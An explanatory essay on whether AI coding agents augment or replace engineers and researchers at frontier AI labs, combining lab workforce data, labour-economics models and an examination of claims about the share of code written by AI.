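# Augmentation versus replacement of engineers and researchers inside frontier AI labs

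## The staff of a frontier AI lab and the tools they use

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. To make a model, a lab first runs a program that adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well, a stage called pretraining. It then trains the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Both stages need large clusters of specialised chips, as well as people who write the software, keep the machines running and work out which changes to the training method will improve the next model.

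The labs now hand a growing part of that work to the models. This could augment the staff, meaning that AI raises what a worker produces while the employer still wants that worker, or replace them, meaning that AI does work the employer would otherwise have paid a person to do. Outsiders find it hard to tell which is happening, partly because the labs publish most of the evidence about themselves, and partly because the jobs are less distinct than their titles suggest.

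### Who does what

Software engineers build the products and systems around the model. Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, Claude Developer Platform (Backend)*, for example, is a job working on the platform that other companies use to build applications on Claude, the company's family of models.

Research engineers, whom some companies call machine-learning engineers, work on experiments and training. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), written after a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with lab staff, academics and officials, lists the typical tasks of research engineers and research scientists. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and collect datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected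 results and decide which projects get computing power.

Managers have different duties. Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Research Tools* lists them as setting the team's priorities, designing its processes, coaching its members and recruiting new ones, and the list does not include writing code.

Toner and colleagues concede that the scientist's and the engineer's work often overlaps. Google DeepMind keeps the two titles separate, but its research engineers work closely with research scientists to turn research into experiments. In *Join the team making AI safe*, a careers page from 2025, Anthropic told applicants that the old boundary between engineering and research had "dissolved", that both kinds of hire share the title Member of Technical Staff, and that all of its papers had engineers as co-authors. It also said that applicants still fall into two clusters, one stronger in engineering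 and the other in research, and that it interviews them accordingly. People's skills can therefore still differ even where their titles are the same. A forecast that AI will replace engineers and spare researchers is hard to apply to a lab where one person does both kinds of work.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how tasks change as staff gain experience. A newcomer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. Later the same person gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to devise the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. On this account, junior and senior work differ mainly in how much of the problem the worker has to define.

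### One project, from question to decision

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), written for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, draws on interviews with eight researchers about their work. One had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others, and the computation it ordinarily needs grows steeply as the text gets longer. Sparse attention skips most pairs of words to reduce that computation, ideally with little loss of quality.

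Someone first has to decide that an idea is worth trying, which requires knowing where the current model wastes computing power, what other groups have attempted and how much room for improvement is left. This planning involves no coding. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed its importance, though their descriptions suggest that it takes little time compared with carrying out the idea.

The next step is to design the experiment by choosing which model to modify, what to compare it with, and which score will count as success. This is still mostly thinking, but it soon involves programming. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) count writing code and preparing datasets as part of experiment design, whereas Toner and colleagues assign those jobs to the engineer.

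Then somebody writes the code. In the sparse-attention case, this means replacing the ordinary attention in an existing codebase with the new version and getting it to run. The work is typing and a lot of debugging. All eight of Owen's interviewees called engineering and debugging time-consuming, including those who had moved up into planning and management. One described code that raises no error but produces mathematically wrong results. Such bugs are harder to find because a person has to know what the right results should look like.

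The modified model now needs chips. A lab has a limited supply, so experiments can hold each other up. Anthropic employs whole teams to ease this shortage, and the manager in its *Engineering Manager, ML Acceleration* leads people whose purpose is to get the most out of the company's computing power. A small trial may need only a command to start it, but a large training run needs watching. Chan and colleagues note that the people watching rely on rules of thumb and step in during the run. For example, staff in the role described in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* are on call during model launches, sometimes on evenings and weekends, and trace faults that may lie in a chip, in the network or in the mathematics of the training. They write some code, but much of the job is diagnosis under time pressure.

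If the sparse version scores worse than the original, the idea may be bad, the code may have a bug, or the trial may have been too small to show the benefit. One of Owen's interviewees said some methods that fail on small models work on very large ones, so a failed small trial does not prove the idea is bad. The researcher has to decide which explanation is most likely. The last step is to drop the idea, fix the code, or argue for a bigger run that would take resources from someone else's experiment, and then the cycle starts again.

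The interviewees disagreed about how much of this cycle is typing code. Owen showed them a sample task very like this one, in which an AI system would swap in sparse attention and test the result. One said that a model able to do such things would automate 60% of their time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Eight people is a small sample, some of them worked outside industry, and they spoke in 2024, before the tools changed, so their account is better evidence for the order of the steps than for how long each takes today.

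### From code completion to agents

When Anthropic started in 2021, its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as people did at any other technology company. The first AI tools that programmers used widely offered code completion. GitHub Copilot, previewed in 2021, suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed, which the programmer accepted or ignored. From 2023, staff could also ask a chatbot for a short piece of code and paste the answer into their editor. With either tool, the person still ran the program, read the error message and decided what to try next. In the sparse-attention project, these tools would have sped up the typing and perhaps some of the debugging.

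With coding agents, people no longer had to run the code themselves. Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity are similar products. A person describes what they want, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program, looks at what went wrong and tries again until the program works or the agent needs an answer from the person. This covers most of the loop that Owen's interviewees had found slow.

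At first people gave these agents little autonomy. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said that they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were easy to check, dull, or low-stakes, and kept high-level design and anything that called for "taste", the field's word for skill in choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and interpreting the results. Sometimes explaining how a team's code works took longer than making the change themselves. Even so, usage logs showed that Claude Code went from taking about 10 actions between human inputs to about 20 in six months.

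One researcher in that study was already running many copies of Claude at once, each exploring a different approach to the same problem. By 2026 this had become a common way to work at Anthropic, with agents running for hours and passing pieces of a job to other agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The ratio shows how thinly people have spread their attention, but not how much work has moved to agents, because an hour of agent work doesn't equal a fixed amount of human work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and staff now build tools to keep track of their agents. An engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described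 "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are also spending more time in meetings.

A researcher with the sparse-attention question could now give five variants to five agents and compare the results. The researcher would still pick the variants, find the chips and decide whether to trust the results. An Anthropic employee described this arrangement in the June essay as one where "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them". Anthropic also uses a model to check each proposed change for bugs before it enters the shared codebase. An employee of a frontier company, possibly also Anthropic, told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he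 could have built alone.

Most of this history comes from Anthropic, which sells the tools it describes and chose which quotations to print. Toner and colleagues provide some outside support. They heard in private conversations, at the workshop and elsewhere, that heavy use inside the labs is real and not just marketing. They add that lab researchers often get new models before the public does, so the tools inside a lab tend to be ahead of those that outside studies examine.

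### Tasks, roles and headcount

People who argue about whether AI is replacing lab staff often mean different things by "replacing." A task is a single piece of work, such as fixing a bug or plotting the results of a run. A role is the set of tasks a company hires someone to do at a given level. Headcount is the number of people on the payroll.

Replacing a task is the mildest of these. For example, an agent writes the sparse-attention code, and the researcher who used to write it spends the month on something else. But an agent may also do work that nobody was going to do. In April 2026, by Anthropic's account, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened. If so, the agent replaced no one, and it would be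 a mistake to count the four years as lost engineering employment. Toner and colleagues decline to separate augmentation from replacement because people and AI systems mix their contributions in complicated ways. That seems reasonable for single tasks, but it leaves open what happens to jobs.

A company replaces a role when it stops hiring for that set of tasks, either because agents now do most of them or because a more senior colleague can absorb the rest. This can happen without anyone losing a job. Junior roles look more exposed than others because they consist largely of the well-specified tasks that people hand to agents first.

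A lab's headcount can grow while agents take over tasks and juniors become a smaller share of hires, as happened at Anthropic. NDTV, in its account of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires from early 2025, while technical hiring kept growing and the company tripled in size within a year. The growth is weak evidence about AI's effect on hiring in either direction, because without the agents Anthropic might have hired even more people, or it might have had less to sell and hired fewer.

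Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given two answers about AI's effect on jobs in general, Fortune (2026) reported. In May he argued that when AI takes over most of a job, the remaining 10% "expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. In June he suggested that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The first answer assumes that there is plenty more of the remaining work and that it is worth paying for. The second becomes more likely if agents learn to do that work too, or if employers run out of uses for it. Economists would ask whether AI complements a lab's engineers and researchers or substitutes for them. For a lab where AI can already write the code with little human time, that means asking whether cheaper machine work makes it want more of them or fewer.

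## When AI complements workers and when it substitutes for them

AI complements a kind of worker if cheaper AI makes employers want more of those workers at a given wage, and substitutes for them if it makes employers want fewer. The definition applies separately to each kind of worker, so the same coding agent can complement a lab's senior researchers and substitute for its junior engineers.

### Augmentation as a label for conversations

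The word "augmentation" also has a narrower use, which causes much confusion. Anthropic's Economic Index, launched in February 2025, sorts conversations with Claude by how the user works with it (Anthropic, 2025). A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task and takes the result, or if Claude works from feedback, such as error messages, until the task is done. It counts as augmentation if the user refines a draft with Claude, asks for an explanation, or has Claude check work the user has done. In the first sample, of about a million conversations, 57% were augmentation and 43% automation.

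Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that automation was more common than augmentation in Anthropic's chat product by August 2025, but fell back to 45% in November, against 52% for augmentation. Automation dominates where companies connect Claude directly to their own software.

These percentages describe how people use a chatbot, but automation can raise an employer's demand for workers and augmentation can lower it. A researcher who gives five experiments to five agents and leaves them to run is automating, yet the lab may want more researchers who can do that. A senior engineer who works through a bug with Claude step by step is augmenting, but may be doing a job that would otherwise have gone to a junior colleague.

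Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found something like substitution when they studied firms' adoption of GitHub Copilot, the code-completion tool, from 2023 to mid-2025. Firms that adopt such tools early tend to be growing already, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the timing of 5,414 large firms' contract reviews with GitHub. The review dates were set before Copilot existed, and firms with earlier reviews tended to adopt it earlier. Among firms that adopted because of this timing, technical hiring was 29% lower after a year. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady and departures did not rise.

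Other experiments had found that novices gain the most from AI on individual tasks. So a worker can become much more productive with a tool and still be a worse hire if the tool helps a senior colleague do without them. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the firms are big established companies rather than AI labs. Still, the result makes it hard to treat "collaborative" tools as safe for workers.

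### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) provides the standard framework for when AI complements workers and when it substitutes for them. It treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation moves some tasks from people to machines.

Automating tasks has a displacement effect, because the employer needs fewer hours of human work on them. It also has a productivity effect, because the product becomes cheaper to make, so the firm may sell more of it and need more work on the tasks that people still do. In a lab, agents that debug experiments displace human debugging, but if experiments become cheaper, the lab may run more of them and need more people to design them. The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If an agent costs almost as much as an engineer,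 it displaces as much work as a cheaper agent would but leaves the lab little extra money to expand.

Finally, technology can create tasks in which people have the advantage, such as building the tools that Anthropic's staff use to keep track of their agents. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, such tasks always raise demand for labour, but there may not be enough of them. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

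### A hundred engineers

The productivity effect can outweigh displacement. For example, suppose a firm has 100 engineers, wages are its only cost, and AI doubles each engineer's output. The cost per unit of output halves, and so does the price if competition forces the firm to pass on the saving.

The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^e. Each engineer produces twice as much as before, so the firm needs 100 × 2^e ÷ 2 engineers. That comes to about 71 engineers if *e* is 0.5, 100 if it is 1 and 200 if it is 2.

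More powerful AI makes the effect on employment larger but doesn't change its direction. If AI multiplies output per engineer by ten, the 71 becomes 32 and the 200 becomes 1,000. So people who agree about how good the tools are can still disagree about jobs if they disagree about *e*. For software, *e* is uncertain, and *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats it as an open question whether cheaper production will expand demand more than proportionally.

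Optimists often appeal to the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), this helps workers only if demand responds strongly to price and the technology is a poor substitute for human skill. The formula above assumes the second condition, because every extra unit of output in it needs an engineer.

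*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops that assumption by simulating a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for positions. With an elasticity of 1.5, the formula predicts that the firm would grow to 141 engineers. In the simulation, unemployment instead rises by 7.2 percentage points, mostly because firms hire fewer people. The rise nearly vanishes only at elasticities of 4 and above, when firms grow enough to absorb both the AI workers and the humans. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that an elasticity slightly above one is much less reassuring once AI can do the extra work itself.

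A frontier lab also departs from the formula's assumptions because it spends much of its money on computing power, so doubling each engineer's output cuts total costs by much less than half. Suppose wages are 20% of costs, an illustrative figure, and other costs per unit of output stay the same. The unit cost then falls by only 10%. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by 23%. Since each engineer produces twice as much, a firm that started with 100 engineers now needs 62, rather than the 200 it would need if wages were its only cost.

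| Price elasticity of demand | AI doubles output, wages are the only cost | AI multiplies output by ten, wages are the only cost | AI doubles output, wages are 20% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 32 | 53 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,000 | 62 |

On these numbers the elasticity would have to be about 6.6 just to keep all 100 engineers.

However, labs don't have to pay their staff out of current sales. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round, and a lab spending investors' money can hire people to work on a model it hasn't sold yet. Its headcount then depends on what investors expect, and cheaper engineering may never affect its prices.

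Labs also race each other. If every lab gets the same agents, one that uses them to halve its staff and keep its old pace will fall behind a lab that keeps everyone and goes faster. This is a bit like facing very elastic demand, because a slightly better model can win customers from rivals. The race gives a lab a strong reason to spend any savings on faster progress, but it might spend them on chips rather than staff.

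### The bottleneck argument

The argument that AI will complement researchers rests largely on the idea that their tasks depend on each other. The economist Michael Kremer proposed the "O-ring" theory in 1993, naming it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his theory, one bad step ruins the whole product, so the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks.

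In a simplified example, a researcher has 30 hours to spend on the design, code and interpretation of an experiment. The quality of each part is the hours spent on it divided by ten, and the experiment's value is the product of the three qualities. Spending ten hours on each part gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If an agent writes the code at quality 1, the researcher can spend 15 hours on each of the other parts, which gives 1.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 2.25. Automating a third of the researcher's original work therefore more than doubles the experiment's value.

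Handing over the code is worthwhile once the agent's quality exceeds 0.44, even if it is worse at coding than the researcher was. But if the agent is equally good at all three parts, handing over a second one is worthwhile only when the agent's quality exceeds 0.75, because the researcher now has more time for that part and does it better. Gans and Goldfarb object to forecasts that score a job's tasks one by one and average the scores, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. They conclude that such forecasts overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, and that workers' income can rise while AI takes over part of their job.

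Dario Amodei's remark that the last 10% of a job expands to fill the day fits this argument, as Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. But Gans also points out that if 90% of lawyers' work were automated, they might just have less to do, and clients would then need fewer lawyers. The argument establishes that each remaining worker becomes more valuable, though the number who remain still depends on demand.

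Whether AI complements workers also depends on whether extra hours improve the remaining work. That is doubtful for planning, since Owen's interviews suggest that planning takes little time. If a researcher can pick a good experiment in an afternoon, two free weeks might not improve the choice much. And if a project is waiting for chips, more human attention won't get it those chips sooner.

A company can also change which tasks make up a job. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* distinguishes strong bundles of tasks, which one person has to do together, from weak ones, which a firm can split up. An accountant has a strong bundle, interpreting the tax law for a particular client and carrying legal responsibility for the audit, while a bookkeeping clerk has a weak one, recording transactions and reconciling ledgers. The US government projects that the number of bookkeeping, accounting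 and auditing clerks will fall by 6% over a decade. Fixing well-specified bugs looks like a weak bundle. The sparse-attention project is harder to split, because whoever interprets a poor result has to know whether the code could be to blame. Still, a lab might give three researchers' coding to agents and keep one researcher to judge all the results.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Even when a job survives, automation can make it easier or harder to get. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with two American occupations that computers changed greatly. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to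 $12.43.

Autor and Thompson argue that computers took the easier part of the accounting clerk's job and the harder part of the inventory clerk's. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, so fewer people could do the job and those who could were worth more. Inventory clerks kept the counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. They found the same pattern across 303 occupations, using the rarity and specialisation of the words in each task's description to estimate how much expertise the task required.

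The implication for a lab depends on whether programming is the expert part of the job. For a research scientist, code is mostly a means of testing an idea, so agents that write it would make the remaining work harder on average and shrink the pool of people suited to it. The firms that Raymond and Dillon studied moved in that direction even with experienced software engineers. After the firms adopted Copilot, their new hires had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to hold a postgraduate degree.

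An engineer whose main asset is fluency in a particular programming language is at risk if AI lets people without that fluency do the same work. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub. In the month a developer started using Claude Code, the number of languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Quispe and Xu acknowledge that some people probably installed the agent because they had just begun a project in an unfamiliar language, so the tool may not have caused all of the increase. They also stress that the developer still has to specify what the program should do and check that it does it. If checking is the scarcer skill, removing the language barrier lets more people into entry-level work without making good reviewers easier to find.

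The accounting clerk example is limited evidence for how AI will affect workers. Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, and they concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because employers needed no more bookkeeping. Their evidence also ends in 2018. AI may not start with the easy tasks, since Appel and colleagues found that the tasks people bring to Claude require more education than the average task in the economy. Removing those tasks would leave work that requires less skill on average, though not in every occupation.

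### Until the last human task

The most pessimistic argument is that AI complements people now but will not keep doing so. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which tasks differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, and the threshold rises over time. Since the economy needs all the tasks, automating the easy ones at first makes human work on the hard ones more valuable, and wages rise.

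As the threshold rises, workers crowd into the remaining tasks until there are enough people to do them. At that point an extra worker is worth no more than the machine capacity that could do the same work. In the simplest version of the model, people and machines are equally productive on the tasks machines can do. If machines can supply three times as much work as people, wages drop once machines can do three quarters of the tasks, even though only people can do the rest. More machines would delay the drop, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their scenario where AI takes five years to learn every task, wages start to collapse in year 3, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

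New tasks may not help workers much. Korinek and Suh break work down into tiny operations, such as recalling a fact or evaluating a piece of text, and argue that new jobs mostly recombine old operations. Writing instructions for an AI model is a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, writing, reading and judging. If AI can do all of those, it can do the new job from the start.

If the list of tasks has no end and enough of the remaining tasks are very hard to automate, the collapse doesn't have to happen and wages can rise forever. Society might also choose to keep some jobs human, like those of priests and judges. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *what will remain for people to do* identifies tasks where people want a human to exercise moral judgement. A lab has a few of these, such as deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but it's hard to see them employing thousands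 of people.

The model describes wages in a whole economy, so it doesn't predict how many people one company will employ. A version with workers of different skills may be closer to a lab. In that version, a shrinking group of people whose work AI cannot yet do earns more and more, while everyone else's labour loses value. Pay for top researchers could therefore rise even as AI replaces most of their colleagues.

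### One more hire or more computing power

For a lab, these arguments come down to how to divide its budget between people and computing power for agents. It does best by spending each additional dollar on whichever adds more, until the last dollar spent on each adds the same.

Comparing a salary with the bill for an AI model understates the cost of using agents because it leaves out the people who supervise them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts heavy agent use at $500–2,000 per developer per month, which is the cost of equipping a developer rather than replacing one. The paper adds 45–90 minutes to specify each medium-sized feature, 4.3 minutes of a senior developer's time to check each suggestion, and the cost of fixing defects that get through. At that rate, checking a hundred suggestions would take more than seven hours. The checking figure dates from 2024 and today's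 agents may need less supervision, but the lab still has to include the cost of supervisors in the comparison.

A lab also has to consider what else its chips could do, since a chip running a coding agent cannot train the next model or serve a customer at the same time. When chips are scarce, the lab gives up more for an hour of agent work than the money it spends on electricity and rent, and an engineer who saves chip time is worth more. A shortage of computing power can therefore protect some jobs that agents could do.

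In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that if AI can eventually do all work and computing power keeps growing, a worker will be worth the computing power their work saves. If reproducing a year of a researcher's work took $200,000 of computing, no lab would pay the researcher more than that for the year. If agents learned to do the same work with a quarter of the computing, the ceiling would drop to $50,000.

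In Restrepo's account, people and computing power multiply each other before that point. For example, if ten researchers with ten units of computing produce 10 × 10 = 100 units of output, an eleventh researcher would add 10. With twice the computing, the same researcher would add 20, so buying chips gives the lab more reason to hire. After that point, the contributions of people and computing are added together instead. Each researcher contributes a fixed amount however many chips the lab has, so buying more chips no longer gives it more reason to hire.

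No lab has reached that end state for all its work, but a lab can be close to it for one kind of work and far from it for another. If agents can finish a specified task with little checking, buying more chips becomes a direct alternative to hiring a junior engineer. But a person who still has to decide what the chips should run becomes more valuable with every new cluster. The same lab could therefore sensibly turn down the junior engineer and raise its offer to the senior researcher.

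## The share of code written by AI

The more of its engineers' work agents can already do, the closer a lab is to buying chips instead of hiring engineers. Lab leaders usually gauge this by citing the share of their company's code that AI writes. At Anthropic, that share rose from a few percent to more than 90% in under two years. But leaders have counted different things, and even a consistent count would be a poor measure of how much labour AI has saved.

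### The claims in order

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may be" writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, and he expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and how to design it. Others often left out these qualifications. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Releases a Report That Confirms AI Is 'Displacing Workers'* reported the twelve-month forecast as a prediction that AI would write "every line of code" within a year.

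In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". A few weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", though "not uniformly".

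Google's figures cover new code across the whole company, most of whose engineers don't build AI models. AI's share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 75% in *Cloud Next ‘26*. He counts code that AI generates and engineers approve, according to Kanchwala (2026), *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

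The first claims that AI writes 100% of code came from individuals. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote that he had not edited code by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests (sets of proposed changes) on one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" also said that AI wrote 100% of his code. Cherny thought the figure for the whole of Anthropic was "pretty much 100%", but a company spokesperson gave 70% to 90%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*. The spokesperson's range is the better guide to the company, because people who announce that they have stopped writing code by hand are likely to be the heaviest users.

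OpenAI's best-known figure, that AI writes 80% of its code, is harder to interpret. It comes from press reports of remarks that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made at a Sequoia Capital event at the end of April 2026. JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying that coding agents went from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code" during December, and "your code" could mean any programmer's. Earlier in April, Brockman had described the same jump as a change in the share of typical engineering *tasks* that models could do, which is a different measure. He also said it was "hard to know what percent is not" written by AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) takes this to suggest that AI plays some part in 80% of the coding work, which is a much weaker claim than that it writes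 80% of the lines.

Anthropic gave its first documented figure in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic noted that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. The Decoder used the leaders' number in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

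The newest figure comes from documents Anthropic first filed in October 2026 for its planned stock-market listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September.

### What counts as a line written by AI

To attribute a line to AI, a company needs to match a record of what the tool wrote against the code that engineers merged. A coding agent can log its own edits and label the resulting change. The match can miss AI-written code if an engineer copies it out of a chat window or a formatting program rearranges it afterwards. Labels can also overstate AI's share, since an engineer may rewrite half of an agent's work and leave the label on all of it.

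Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines merged to production that it could trace to Claude. It calls the figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and because people didn't write all the remaining lines by hand, since some are in files that other programs generate automatically. It doesn't explain how it treats lines that Claude wrote and a person then changed.

These decisions can change the share a lot. Suppose an engineer types 300 lines in a month and accepts 100 more from a code-completion tool. An agent writes 600 lines for the same product, and the engineer rewrites parts of 300 of them. The agent also writes 500 lines of tests, which check whether the product works, and 1,500 lines of scripts that the engineer runs once and throws away.

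| What the company counts | Lines credited to AI | All lines counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's product code that nobody changed | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Also completions | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Also agent code that the engineer edited | 700 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Also tests | 1,200 | 1,500 | 80% |
| Also throwaway scripts | 2,700 | 3,000 | 90% |

The engineer types the same 300 lines in every row. The numbers are invented, but the last two rows differ in the way Anthropic says its measured 80% differs from its leaders' 90%.

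Surveys and outside studies use still other definitions. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That definition includes a lot of help that Anthropic's line count would miss, yet the result is far below the labs' figures. Nolan cites a study in the journal *Science* that put AI's share of new Python functions by American programmers on GitHub at about 29%. The labs are therefore probably well ahead of other programmers, though the exact gap is unclear.

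Google has also measured whether AI-written code lasts. It trained a model on its own code and development records and compared it with its general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a blind test among 29,000 of its developers. HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*, a Japanese summary of Google's research paper, reports that the proportion of AI-written lines left unaltered after 14 days rose by 16.8% with the customised model. These lines did not need immediate repair, but they may still have been unnecessary. The same summary describes more than 75% of Google's code as "created or drafted" by AI, and a draft may still need a lot of human work.

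Anthropic's September figure is less well defined than its May one. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus does not specify whether a contribution is a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or how much of Claude's code is used without human edits. Anthropic also warned investors that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the regulator has not passed judgement on its accuracy. Anthropic has legal reasons to be careful about such numbers while it prepares to sell shares, but it also advertises Claude Code, which gives it a commercial interest in high figures.

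Another figure in the filing gives a rough check on Claude's share. Anthropic reported that code volume per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that code, the remaining 10% would be more than 4.5 times the average engineer's output in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of the code. Engineers who now mostly direct and review agents are unlikely to be writing that much more by hand, so either Claude's share is well above 90% or other programs generate much of the rest.

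### Was Amodei's forecast right?

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, posted about seven months after the forecast, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that the forecast had not come true. Redwood charitably read it as a claim about Anthropic alone, since a claim about all professional programming would have been much further off. It used merged code as its measure because that is what it thought people usually mean by code that an engineer has written. By that measure, a minority of Anthropic's teams had reached 90%, but Redwood put the company's average at more like 50%. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run only once, the share was probably closer to 90%.

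Redwood based these estimates on Amodei's statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so the 50% is an informed guess. Amodei's qualification to Benioff supports Redwood's main point, because if only "many teams" had reached 90%, the company as a whole very likely had not. Redwood also complained that Amodei had said the forecast was true before softening the claim, which led journalists to repeat the stronger version. It asked Anthropic to publish a number and explain precisely how the company had measured it.

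The May 2026 figure largely met that request. Amodei had forecast 90% within six months, but 14 months later the measured share of merged code was just over 80%. If "contributions" in the prospectus means roughly the same as merged lines, the measured share passed 90% in the next four months. Redwood's guess of 9 to 15 months from March 2025 also looks slightly too early, though gaps in Anthropic's tracing mean that the true share could have passed 90% by May. Amodei's date was therefore too early by roughly eight months to a year, though he was right that a lab would get there soon.

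Redwood also guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of very little value. Staff at an AI company may also use its tools as much as possible to learn how they work, which raises the share without saving time. Similarly, the engineer Han-Chung Lee argues, according to The Next Web, that companies produce internal AI productivity numbers to meet adoption targets that nobody can audit.

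A reader of Redwood's post argued that if the 90% refers to code that engineers have checked and merged, a less than twofold gain would mean that the quality of merged code had collapsed, and a less than fourfold gain would be surprising. But quality need not have fallen if engineers spend much of their time on work other than writing code.

### How much time free code can save

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them, or 30%, writing code. The other 28 go to finding out what people need, diagnosing failures, reviewing colleagues' changes, waiting for results and attending meetings. If AI wrote all the code and this took none of the engineer's time, the other tasks would still take 28 hours, so the engineer would finish the week's work 40 ÷ 28 ≈ 1.43 times as fast.

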